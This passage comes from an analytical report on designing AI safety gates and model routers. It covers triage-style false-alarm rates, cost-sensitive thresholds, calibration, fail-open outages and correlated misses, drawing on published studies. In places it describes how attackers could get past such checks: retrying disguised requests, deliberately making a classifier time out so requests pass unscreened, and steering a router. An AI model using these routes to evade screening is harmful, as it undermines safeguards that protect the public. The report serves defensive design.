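| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
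| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 flags are right, or about 9%. The share is low because harmful requests are rare, not because the gate performs badly. Trauma surgeons would call this an overtriage rate of 91%, which is within the range for Danish children. There are 200 false alarms for each miss, compared with about ten under the trauma standard.

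Whether 999 false alarms are too many depends on what the service does with a flagged request.

If the system refuses, none of the 999 people gets an answer. Some will reword the question or go to another service, but a refusal could harm someone who urgently needs to know about a dangerous mix of medicines.

If a slower, more accurate check reviewed every flagged request, each person would wait about half a second longer, based on the 569 milliseconds the large model took in Broyde and Joshi's tests. The added wait for all 1,094 people would total about ten minutes. A more serious problem is that the second check can also make mistakes. If it cleared 90% of the false alarms but also 5% of the harmful requests, about 100 people would still be flagged wrongly, and misses would rise from 5 to about 10.

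If flagged requests go to a weaker model, everyone still gets an answer, and users lose only the difference in quality between the two models. If the weaker model did just as well on nine requests in ten, about 100 of the 999 wrongly flagged people would get a worse answer. They would mostly be people with hard questions, such as professional biologists, who have the most to gain from the stronger model. How much a false alarm hurts a user therefore depends partly on the difficulty of the request, even when the safety gate judges only harm.

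The operator could raise the gate's threshold to reduce false alarms. If sensitivity then fell to 90% and specificity rose to 99.9%, the gate would miss 10 harmful requests instead of 5, but flag only 100 harmless ones instead of 999. Each extra miss would prevent about 180 false alarms. That would not be worthwhile if a false alarm meant half a second's wait, but it might be if a false alarm meant refusal and the harmful requests were mostly for insulting poems.

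For biology, Anthropic judged that even a very large number of false alarms was worth it. Its tests indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably still have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Most of the 5 missed requests in the table would probably lead to no harm. But the worst case is so bad that the average harm from a miss depends almost entirely on how likely that case is, and nobody can estimate that likelihood well.

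### How requests differ from patients

Unlike most patients, people who send harmful requests may disguise them, and if one version fails they can try another. If a gate had an independent 95% chance of catching each attempt, an attacker would have a better than even chance of getting through within 14 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and an account flagged 13 times should attract attention. Still, sensitivity on a fixed set of test prompts predicts a gate's performance against a determined attacker less well than triage sensitivity predicts performance on next week's patients.

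An undertriaged patient also remains in the building, where a nurse may notice that they look worse or a routine ECG may reveal the heart attack. This is partly why the average delay was only 8 minutes. A harmful request that passes screening can get a full answer within seconds, so unless the service also checks the response, there is no time to catch the mistake. The Californian result on deaths is therefore a poor reason to worry less about missed harm in AI.

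Trauma centres have to check their decisions against patient outcomes. The American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022) requires every trauma centre to review all trauma deaths and transfers to hospice, and decide whether better care might have changed the outcome. Each centre must also audit how accurately it calls out its trauma teams, and complete at least 80% of patient records within 60 days of discharge.

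An AI company can ask experts to read a sample of the requests its gate let through, but it seldom learns what users did with the answers. It hears much more about false alarms, because researchers and programmers complain when they lose access to a good model. A company that adjusted its gate mainly in response to feedback would therefore tend to loosen it, even if it already let through too many dangerous requests.

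False alarms in medical triage and in AI screening also affect different people. An overtriaged patient takes up a bed and a nurse that someone sicker may need. When software automatically handles a wrongly flagged request, the mistake mostly affects the person who sent it. This makes a high rate of false alarms easier to tolerate in AI than the bombing studies might suggest.

The exception is human review. Suppose the service sends all 1,094 flagged requests to a team that can read only 200 before the next batch arrives. If the team picks them at random, it will see about 17 of the 95 harmful ones. If the gate still caught all 95 with only 100 false alarms instead of 999, the team could read all 195 flagged requests. The extra false alarms would keep reviewers from harmful requests, as overtriage after a bombing may keep medical staff from the patients who need them.

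## Whether one scale or threshold can serve both purposes

Once an operator has decided how bad a missed harm is compared with a false alarm, they can calculate the threshold for a safety gate with simple arithmetic. The same arithmetic works for choosing a model and for making both decisions at once, so the operator can use it to find out when a one-step design does worse than two separate decisions.

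### From costs to a threshold

Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, C_missed the cost of answering a harmful request, and C_false the cost of flagging a harmless one. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the gate flags the request, the expected cost (the average over many such requests) is (1 − p) × C_false. If the gate lets it through, the expected cost is p × C_missed. Flagging is cheaper when

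p × C_missed > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_missed)

If missing a harmful request is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging is 1 ÷ (1 + 19), or 5%. The gate should then flag a request with a 6% chance of being harmful, even though it has a 94% chance of being harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the similar example of a bank, which can sensibly refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate.

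Broyde and Joshi's medical assistant shows how much the threshold can matter. With a threshold of 50%, their small classifier missed 9 of 500 violations and raised 2 false alarms. Their figures for a threshold of 5% imply that the classifier alone would have missed 1 violation and raised 18 false alarms. It would look less accurate, with 19 errors instead of 11. But if a missed violation is given 19 times the weight of a false alarm, the weighted total of errors falls from 173 to 37.

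The rule also works for choosing a model. Suppose sending an easy request to the large model wastes money, which we count as a loss of 1, and sending a hard request to the small model gives a bad answer, which we count as a loss of 4. The large model is worth using when the chance that the request is hard exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely and cheaply, argues that a router should also consider how serious a failure would be. The same formula can account for this. If a bad answer about a drug dose counts as a loss of 40 instead of 4, the threshold drops to about 2.4%.

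The 5% and 20% thresholds apply to different probabilities and are based on different consequences, so changing one is no reason to change the other.

### The likeliest label can be the worst choice

Suppose a classifier estimates that a request has a 20% chance of being harmful, a 50% chance of being harmless and easy, and a 30% chance of being harmless and hard. The service can send it to the small model, send it to the large one or block it. The table uses the costs above.

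| Action | If harmful (20%) | If harmless and easy (50%) | If harmless and hard (30%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 19 | 0 | 4 | 5.0 |
| Large model | 19 | 1 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Block | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

The small model's expected loss, for example, is 0.2 × 19 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.0. Blocking has by far the lowest expected loss, even though the request has an 80% chance of being harmless.

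A one-step classifier that picks the most likely label would label this request "harmless and easy" and send it to the small model, which is the worst of the three options. Classifiers commonly choose labels this way. Ferrer (2022) shows in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* that picking the most likely label is the right rule only if every mistake is equally bad.

The penalties here are invented, but the result doesn't depend much on the penalty for refusing a harmless request. One could argue that this penalty should be larger than the one for wasting a little computation, but blocking remains the best choice unless it exceeds about 5.4.

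### A joint decision is never worse

Someone who favours the one-step design can fairly reply that the mistake in this example came from the rule for picking a label. A single step would block the request too if it chose the action with the lowest expected loss.

If the probabilities are accurate, a joint decision can never be worse on average than two separate ones. Under either approach, the service blocks the request, sends it to the small model or sends it to the large one. The joint rule chooses whichever of these three actions has the lowest expected cost, so separate decisions can at best match it. Ferrer gives the general rule, which multiplies an action's cost in each possible situation by the probability of that situation, adds up the results, and chooses the action with the smallest total. There can be more actions than situations. For example, a patient either has a brain tumour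 or doesn't, but a doctor looking at the scan can operate, send the patient home or order more tests.

A joint decision is sometimes strictly better than a gate followed by a router. For example, a request might be 2% likely to be harmful, 78% likely to be harmless and easy, and 20% likely to be harmless and hard. A gate with a 5% threshold lets it through, and the router selects the large model by a narrow margin, with an expected loss of 1.16. Blocking the request would have had an expected loss of 0.98. The gate makes the wrong decision because its threshold is based on the assumption that answering a harmless request incurs no loss, but here the service may well choose the wrong model.

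The service refuses a request that is 98% likely to be harmless, partly because the request's difficulty is unknown. Many operators would strongly object to this, which would probably mean that the penalty for a refusal in the calculation should be greater than 1.

The loss in the first example came from reducing two quantities to one label. The label "harmless and easy" fits both a request with a 20% chance of harm and one with a 0.1% chance, so later steps can't distinguish between them. A service that keeps the probabilities can apply new weights to them whenever its operators' concerns or its prices change.

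A developer can also train a classifier so that its single label reflects how serious each kind of error is. Under Elkan's formula, lowering the classifier's effective threshold from 50% to 5% requires keeping only one in 19 of the harmless training examples. But Elkan argues that such rebalancing has little effect on some standard kinds of classifier, and recommends training on the data as they are and calculating the decision from the classifier's probabilities. Rebalancing also means retraining the classifier whenever the seriousness of the errors changes.

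The best version of a one-step design estimates harm and difficulty separately and combines them only when choosing an action, which makes it a two-verdict design under this report's definitions.

### Adding a fallback

A fallback like Anthropic's gives the service another action. Suppose that falling back costs 0.2 on a harmless request, because the weaker model's answer is a little worse, and leaves 1.9 of harm on a harmful one, a tenth of the full 19. Considering harm costs alone, and leaving difficulty aside, the expected costs are:

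- **Answer normally:** 19p
- **Fall back:** 0.2(1 − p) + 1.9p
- **Block:** 1 − p

Answering and falling back have the same expected loss when p = 0.2 ÷ 17.3, or about 1.2%. Falling back and blocking have the same expected loss when p = 0.8 ÷ 2.7, or about 30%. The service should therefore answer below 1.2%, fall back between 1.2% and 30%, and block above 30%. The request with a 20% chance of harm now gets an answer from the weaker model, with an expected loss of 0.54 instead of 0.8 for blocking.

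With only two actions, the single threshold was 5%. With a fallback added, the service responds to much weaker suspicions but refuses far fewer people.

The weaker model doesn't have to be very safe for this to work. At p = 5%, answering and blocking both have an expected loss of 0.95, and falling back to the weaker model has a lower one if it removes more than a fifth of the harm. The less harm it removes, the narrower the range of p in which it is the best choice.

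Difficulty also affects these thresholds. If the request is hard and the weaker model's answer would mean a loss of 0.5 for a harmless user instead of 0.2, falling back is best only between about 2.8% and 21%. An advantage of making the final decision jointly is that the service can adjust the thresholds for difficulty, but it needs both estimates to do so.

### More danger can call for less help

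In a hospital, sicker patients usually need more care, so a single scale running from "can wait" to "needs everything now" makes rough sense.

Greater risk can be a reason to use either a stronger model or a weaker one. A person in distress may need a stronger model, as OpenAI assumed when it announced its distress routing, while a would-be attacker should get a weaker one, as with Fable's fallback. OpenAI may also temporarily revoke a customer's access to some models if the customer's suspicious cybersecurity traffic exceeds a set level.

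Suppose a service rates each request for harm and difficulty from 0 to 1 and adds the two ratings. It sends requests scoring below 0.5 to the small model, sends those from 0.5 to 1.5 to the large one, and blocks the rest. A request for a mathematical proof rates 0 for harm and 0.8 for difficulty, while a request for a threatening letter to a neighbour rates 0.8 for harm and 0 for difficulty. Both total 0.8, so the service correctly sends the proof to the large model but also sends the letter there instead of blocking it.

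Doubling the weight on harm would raise the letter's score to 1.6, and the service would block it. But a more ambiguous letter, with a harm rating of 0.4, would then score 0.8 and go to the large model. If that rating is a probability, the large model is the worst choice under the costs from the earlier example. Its expected cost is 8.2, compared with 7.6 for the small model and 0.6 for blocking. Changing the weights can't remove the problem, because as the harm rating of an easy request rises from 0 to 1, its score has to pass through the range assigned to the large model.

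A very heavy weight on harm narrows that range. The Emergency Severity Index (ESI) does something similar by ranking a patient judged to be in danger above any other patient, however many tests the other is expected to need. If harm counted 40 times as much as difficulty, only easy requests with a harm rating between about 1% and 4% would go to the large model by mistake. But a fallback would have been the best action for those slightly suspicious requests, and the scale gives them the strongest model instead.

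A classifier can avoid the problem of direction by treating "small model", "large model", "fall back" and "block" as separate categories with no order. The problem is therefore an argument against a single rising score, which a one-step classifier doesn't have to use.

### Harder requests don't always gain more

Even when routing depends only on difficulty, a scale that favors the larger model more as difficulty rises can be a poor fit. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) points out that a larger model helps only when the small one fails and the large one succeeds. Both models get the easiest requests right, and both may get the hardest ones wrong, so the benefit of using the larger model could rise with difficulty and then fall.

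*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) compares GPT-5.4 with the average of two small models, Gemma-3-12B and Phi-4-14B. The table shows GPT-5.4's accuracy gain over that average in percentage points.

| Difficulty | Competition mathematics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest | +33 | +47 |
| Hard | +46 | +77 |
| Easy | +31 | +40 |
| Easiest | −6 | −2 |

The gain peaks in the second-hardest group on both tests, which suggests using the large model only within a range of difficulty. But the evidence for an upper limit is fairly weak. The hardest groups contain only 33 and 15 questions, and GPT-5.4 still did much better on them, so skipping it there would make sense only if it were quite expensive.

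The losses on the easiest questions also mean little, because the small models got all of those questions right and GPT-5.4 could not have beaten them. The small models also got all of the hardest questions wrong, so the groups seem to reflect the small models' own results.

### When the probabilities are wrong

The main objection to the joint rule is that it needs accurate probabilities, which classifiers often don't produce. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives an example from medical screening, where a missed case is treated as twice as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is one third. A patient with a true risk of 40% should count as positive, but an overconfident model, which pushes its estimates too far towards 0 or 1, puts the risk at 22.9%, below the threshold.

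The same distortion would lead to the wrong decision on the request with a 20% chance of harm. An equally overconfident harm classifier would output 1.5%. If the difficulty estimates were unchanged, the joint rule would estimate an expected loss of 0.91 for using the large model and 0.98 for blocking. It would therefore answer the request, although the true expected loss of answering is 4.3.

A separate gate with a fixed threshold of 5% would make the same mistake, but its developer could easily fix it. Elkan notes that some classifiers give probabilities that are too extreme but still rank cases in roughly the right order. With such a classifier, the developer can try different thresholds on labelled examples and keep the one with the lowest total loss. Here that threshold would be about 0.015%, which is what this classifier outputs when the true risk is 5%, and the gate would block the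 request. This works because a gate needs only the right order, whereas the joint rule adds the loss from harm to the loss from choosing the wrong model and so needs the actual probabilities.

Overconfidence seems to be common. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) asked six general-purpose open-weight models to flag unsafe content in about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, and all six were overconfident. Hu then applied a standard correction called temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of the odds, p ÷ (1 − p), by a number T and converts the result back into a probability. With the best T for each model (2.7 to 9.0), the average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank to between a third and a sixth of its original size.

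Hu reports that the correction leaves the models' decisions unchanged, which is true at a threshold of 50% because the correction moves every estimate towards 50% without crossing it. At a threshold of 5%, it can change many decisions. With T at 2.7, a reported 0.1% chance of harm becomes about 7%, so a request that would have passed is flagged. Operators who set thresholds according to the consequences of errors therefore need this correction more than those who use 50%.

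Good calibration doesn't guarantee good detection. OLMo-2-7B had the smallest calibration error of the five models Hu ranked, but it missed 54% of harmful items. Four dedicated safety models were better calibrated on average than the general-purpose ones and raised fewer false alarms. But one of them, ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed half of the harmful items.

Confident mistakes are also a problem for systems that send only uncertain cases to a second check. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate classifiers in its comparison, made substantially more errors with over 90% confidence than the paper's own model did. Most of those errors would never reach a second check like Broyde and Joshi's.

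### Rare harm changes the sums

About half of Hu's test items and half of Broyde and Joshi's were harmful, but the share in real traffic may be tiny. If so, a classifier trained on balanced data will overstate the risk. A reported 90% chance of harm means odds of 9 to 1. If only one real request in 1,000 is harmful, the correct odds are about 9 to 999, a chance of 0.9%. With a 5% threshold for the corrected chance, the service should let that request through and flag only those the classifier scores at about 98% or more.

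Elkan's version of this correction assumes that only the proportion of harmful requests has changed, and that those requests still look as they did in training. Attackers who disguise their requests break that assumption.

The error rates Hu measured show how much the mix matters. The table gives the average penalty per request if missed harm has a penalty of 19 and a false alarm has a penalty of 1, with two very simple policies for comparison.

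| Moderator | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | Cost if 1 in 10 is harmful | Cost if 1 in 1,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 1.12 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Flag everything | 100% | 0% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Flag nothing | 0% | 100% | 1.90 | 0.02 |

Ferrer recommends this kind of comparison because a classifier that costs more than always making the same decision is worse than useless. Qwen and Gemma pass this test easily when one request in ten is harmful, but all four models fail it when one in 1,000 is harmful, and the service would then do better with no gate.

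This is partly because these are small, older models running at their default thresholds. It also depends on how bad a missed harm is. Using Qwen as a gate becomes worthwhile once a miss is about 200 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio seems plausible for biological weapons but not for rude poems, so a single threshold would be wrong for at least one kind of harm.

The joint rule also depends on estimates of how each model behaves, such as the 1.9 of harm that remains after a fallback, and these estimates can be wrong for unfamiliar requests. In Bhatti and Vaddina's comparison, the model that had looked safest of the 44 responded harmfully 11.3% of the time on new categories, although for each new set of requests, at least one model gave no harmful responses. When the new requests came from the same categories, the model picked as safest was only about 3 percentage points worse than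 the best one.

An operator can protect against some of these errors by adding a fixed limit to the joint rule, so that the service blocks any request above a certain harm score, regardless of the other costs. The developer can set that limit by trial, as with a separate gate. If the probabilities were perfect, the limit could not improve decisions and might make them worse. But with the overconfident classifier described above, it would have reduced the expected cost from 4.3 to 0.8, a much larger reduction than the 0.18 that the joint rule gained over separate decisions in the earlier example.

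## What happens when the shared component fails or is withdrawn

A company may remove a task router for good commercial reasons, and can then lose any safety function that depends on it. OpenAI faced this problem in December 2025. A shared component can also get worse as requests change, or stop responding.

### OpenAI withdraws its router

On 11 December 2025, four months after launching the router, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users to a reasoning model on its free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription. The *ChatGPT release notes* give the reason as "to maximize choice". These users would get GPT-5.2 Instant, the fast model, unless they selected a reasoning model.

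According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, a source told WIRED, which spotted the change, that the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. The Decoder adds that these models are expensive. Shortly after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the router had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the ordinary chat experience, and that it might bring the router back once the technology improved.

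None of these reasons concerns people in distress, but The Decoder and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* both report that distress routing ended for these users too. OpenAI replied that GPT-5.2 Instant now did better on safety tests.

The immediate loss from withdrawing the router was probably smaller than it sounds. Since 3 October, OpenAI had been sending distressed users in automatic mode to GPT-5 Instant, and in December a newer version of that fast model became the default for free users anyway. If OpenAI had withdrawn the router in September, many distressed users would have been left with the August version of Instant, which did badly on OpenAI's hard mental-health test. Slow answers and high costs would have been equally good reasons to withdraw it then.

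Sharing a component with the router might protect safety functions if the router is popular, but this one turned out to be unpopular. A company short of money might cut a separate safety gate sooner than a feature people like, because the gate brings in no customers and adds some delay to every request.

### Was the fast model safe enough?

OpenAI published its test results on the day it withdrew the router. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the GPT-5.2 models improved especially on suicide and self-harm, mental health, and emotional reliance, where GPT-5.1 had scored lower. The tests use deliberately difficult conversations, so the scores don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. The scores are still decent support for OpenAI's reply, because the tests cover the ability that distress routing was meant to supply.

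Other safety results were less reassuring. GPT-5.2 Instant resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-5.1 Instant, though better than the October version of GPT-5 Instant. OpenAI attributed some of the drop to grading errors and the rest to a real decline on some requests for help with illicit activities. GPT-5.2 Instant also refused fewer requests for sexual text, so OpenAI added safeguards outside the model. A new model that is a good replacement for distress routing can therefore be a worse replacement for a jailbreak detector.

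OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to notice warning signs that build up over a conversation. It also introduces "safety summaries", short notes that carry serious warning signs from one conversation to another for a limited time. If someone mentions on Monday that they want to die and asks on Thursday about the effects of a medicine, a classifier that read only Thursday's message would probably treat it as an ordinary health question.

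In OpenAI's tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. In tests across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% and 52% respectively. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary responses written with and without the summaries, which suggests that the extra caution didn't make everyday chats worse.

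Training a model to recognise distress makes the service depend less on a router and more on the model, which OpenAI replaces often. The default for free users was GPT-5.2 Instant in December 2025, GPT-5.5 Instant by May 2026 and GPT-5.6 Luna from August. Each replacement could lose some of what the previous model had learned, as the jailbreak results show. OpenAI tested the 2026 changes on several models partly for this reason. The summaries may carry over more easily because a separate model writes them.

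Recognising distress is also not enough if someone else needs to act on it. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes a test of the parental alerts in ChatGPT's teen mode, which OpenAI announced in August 2026. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and received no alerts. The test covered alerts rather than model choice, but it shows why an operator has to test the action that should follow detection as well as the detector.

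### Keeping the switch for safety

On 14 September 2026, OpenAI also stopped switching Plus and Pro subscribers from the fast model to a reasoning model, but this time it added that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes". According to an OpenAI help page, asking ChatGPT to "think harder" no longer changes the thinking level, but a safety concern still can.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, by November GPT-6 users set the amount of thinking with a slider. The same page describes GPT-5.6 as having both protections trained into the model and real-time checks, which may lead to refusals or further checks for some risky biology and cybersecurity requests.

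This is good evidence for keeping separate outputs. As in October 2025, OpenAI could change one kind of switching without the other only because some part of its system distinguished between them. The notice doesn't specify which requests trigger the safety switch or which model takes over, so it's hard to know how much protection remains. But the safety switch no longer depends on a feature that OpenAI might remove because users find it slow.

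### Choosing the comparison with hindsight

A router can also fail while still running if requests stop resembling the ones it learned from. Bhatti and Vaddina compared a single fixed model with a router that faced this problem, because they had withheld whole categories of harmful request from its training. Their 393 requests came from HELM Safety, a published set of safety tests in which two automated judges had rated each model's responses. They counted a response as harmful if either judge did.

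A router is worth having only if it does better than sending everything to one good model. An operator has to choose that model in advance, using the training categories, whereas a researcher who already has the test results can pick whichever model did best on them.

Suppose model A responds harmfully to 20% of requests in the training categories and model B to 25%, so an operator picks A. On the new categories, A's rate is 30% and B's is 15%. A router that uses a mixture of the two and gets 24% does better than A but worse than B, though nobody could have known to pick B without seeing the results on those categories.

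The same thing happened in the real comparison. The table shows the average share of harmful responses on new categories.

| Models to choose from | Best fixed model, chosen with hindsight | Router | Fixed model, chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 22.3% | 23.0% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 18.1% | 19.5% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 13.9% | 16.2% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 8.2% | 11.3% |

The router loses every comparison with the second column and wins every comparison with the last, although its responses are the same in both. The benefit of hindsight grows with the number of models, because a larger group is more likely to include one that happens to do very well on the test requests. With all 44 models, at least one always had a perfect score, so no router could have won.

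Choosing the fixed model with hindsight helps much less when the test requests come from familiar categories. With two models, it lowered the fixed model's harm rate by 0.3 percentage points when Bhatti and Vaddina split the requests at random, compared with 4.5 points when they held back whole categories. The router also did much better on the random split, beating even the model chosen with hindsight by 1.5 to 3.6 points on average.

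The reason seems to be that the router had learned which categories each model handled badly. Given one request that a model had answered harmfully and one that it hadn't, the router rated the first as riskier 86% of the time in familiar categories but only 65% in new ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

### A router that ignores the request

The router's small wins over a model chosen in advance come with a further problem, which is that they mostly didn't come from routing. For each model, the router computed a score and then chose the model with the lowest:

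score = λ × (predicted harm for this request) + (1 − λ) × (average predicted harm)

The router relies entirely on its prediction for the request when λ is 1, and always picks the model with the lowest average, whatever the request, when λ is 0. Bhatti and Vaddina chose λ using the training data. With 3, 5 or 44 models, the best value was always 0. With two models, it was 0 in four of the five rounds of testing and 0.2 in the other.

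The trained router was therefore picking one model for everything. In 82% to 91% of comparisons with the smaller groups, it picked the same model as the simple policy. With all 44, the two policies agreed in three rounds out of five. Where they disagreed, the router's choice was somewhat better on average, which accounts for almost all of its advantage. A service could get the same benefit by choosing its default model more carefully, without classifying any requests.

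With two models, a perfect router would have cut the harm rate by about 8 points, while this one cut it by 0.7. On AgentDojo, a test of AI agents that use tools, even a perfect choice of model before the agent starts work would have cut harm by less than 2 points, because one model already had almost no failures. Bhatti and Vaddina conclude that safety routing "buys little on these benchmarks" when requests change.

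The size of the effect is uncertain. Bhatti and Vaddina looked for it in seven collections of safety tests and found a large effect only in HELM's. In four of the seven, it failed the statistical test they had set in advance. Much of the HELM result came from 100 requests about copyright, and leaving them out reduced the extra benefit of hindsight on new categories from 4.1 points to 1.1. With 44 models, the 11.3-point benefit shrinks to 1.2 points if only one of the two judges, a GPT model, is used to determine what is harmful. The direction of the effect is more dependable than its size, because a model chosen with hindsight can never do worse on those test results than one chosen in advance.

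These results weaken the argument that choosing a model can itself be the safety decision. This router could distinguish between the models mainly on familiar risks, although a router is supposed to protect users from unfamiliar ones. Attackers can also write requests that steer a router towards a particular model.

The results are only weak evidence against a fallback like Anthropic's, where the operator decides beforehand that one model lacks a dangerous ability. That system has to recognise a risky request, but it doesn't have to predict which of several models will respond safely. The results also don't show that a separate gate would handle new kinds of harm better, since Bhatti and Vaddina didn't test one.

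### When the classifier doesn't answer

Classifiers sometimes crash or take too long, and engineers have to decide what should happen to requests in the meantime. A system "fails open" if it lets those requests continue and "fails closed" if it stops them.

NVIDIA's routing tool, Switchyard, fails open unless an engineer changes the setting. If its classifier returns an error or a low-confidence result, the request goes to a default model, which is the strong one in the built-in policies. This is sensible for a task router, because the user still gets a good answer and the operator only pays a bit more.

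Sending requests to the most capable model when the classifier fails could be the worst default for a service worried about misuse. If the classifier were also the only safety check, every harmful request during an outage would go to that model. An attacker who found inputs that made the classifier time out could cause the failure deliberately.

Switchyard also has an optional setting that suits routing but not screening. Once the classifier returns a high-confidence result, the tool can keep using the same model for the rest of the session without classifying later messages. This works for routing because a programming task that is hard at the start will probably stay hard. Screening has to continue because a harmless conversation may become harmful later, which is why OpenAI trained ChatGPT to detect risks that build up over time.

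A separate safety filter can fail open as well. According to a 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering* documentation, if the filter for the company's hosted OpenAI models is down or too slow, the request "will still complete without content filtering". The response has the normal success code, with an error message in the filter results. A developer who checked only the success code wouldn't know that the filter hadn't run.

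Failing closed isn't always better, though. Suppose 10,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, arrive while a safety gate is down. As in the earlier examples, refusing a harmless request counts as a loss of 1, and sending it to a weaker model counts as a loss of 0.2. Sending a harmful request to the weaker model reduces its harm by 90%.

| What the service does during the outage | Total cost if a miss is 19 times as bad as a refusal | Total cost if it is 5,000 times as bad |
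|---|---|---|
| Answers normally | 190 | 50,000 |
| Uses the weaker model for everyone | 2,017 | 6,998 |
| Refuses everyone | 9,990 | 9,990 |

If the failed component screened for rude poems, the service should probably keep answering normally. If it screened for help with biological weapons, the service should switch everyone to the weaker model, or refuse requests if that model isn't safe enough. The calculation assumes that attackers don't notice the outage. If they do, the share of harmful requests will rise and answering normally will become a worse option.

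When the task router and the safety gate are separate, an operator can let requests through if the router fails and set a stricter default for when the gate fails. In a one-step design, a single error removes both the routing decision and the safety decision, so the same default has to cover a failed cost calculation and a failed safety check. Refusing every request because of a failed cost calculation would be absurd, but continuing as normal without a safety check may be dangerous.

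### Separate checks that miss the same requests

The best counterargument is that separate safety checks trained on similar data can miss the same disguised requests.

The HELM data show how strong such a pattern can be, though they describe models that answer requests, not classifiers that screen them. The average model responded harmfully about a third of the time. If failures were unrelated, two models would both respond harmfully to about one request in nine. Bhatti and Vaddina's results imply that shared failures were more common than that:

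| Models given the same request | All respond harmfully | Expected if failures were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.7% | About 11% |
| 3 | 9.1% | About 4% |
| 5 | 2.9% | About 0.4% |

Adding models still helped, but with five models, shared failures were about seven times as common as they would be if the models failed independently. Some requests seem to be difficult for most models. The other 43 models' responses to a request predicted whether a model would fail on it better than the text of the request did.

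A developer can test two safety checks for this problem by running both on the same harmful requests and counting how many get past both. Suppose there are 1,000 requests and each check misses 100. If the misses are unrelated, about 10 will get past both. If 60 do, the second check catches only 40 of the 100 that the first one missed, even though it catches 90% of harmful requests overall.

The test needs enough misses to be informative. If each check missed only 1% of harmful requests, and the misses were unrelated, a developer would need about 10,000 harmful requests to expect one that both checks missed. Finding none in a small test, as Broyde and Joshi did, is therefore weak evidence that two checks are independent. A better test would use disguised requests and kinds of harm absent from both checks' training data, because the checks are most likely to fail together on those.
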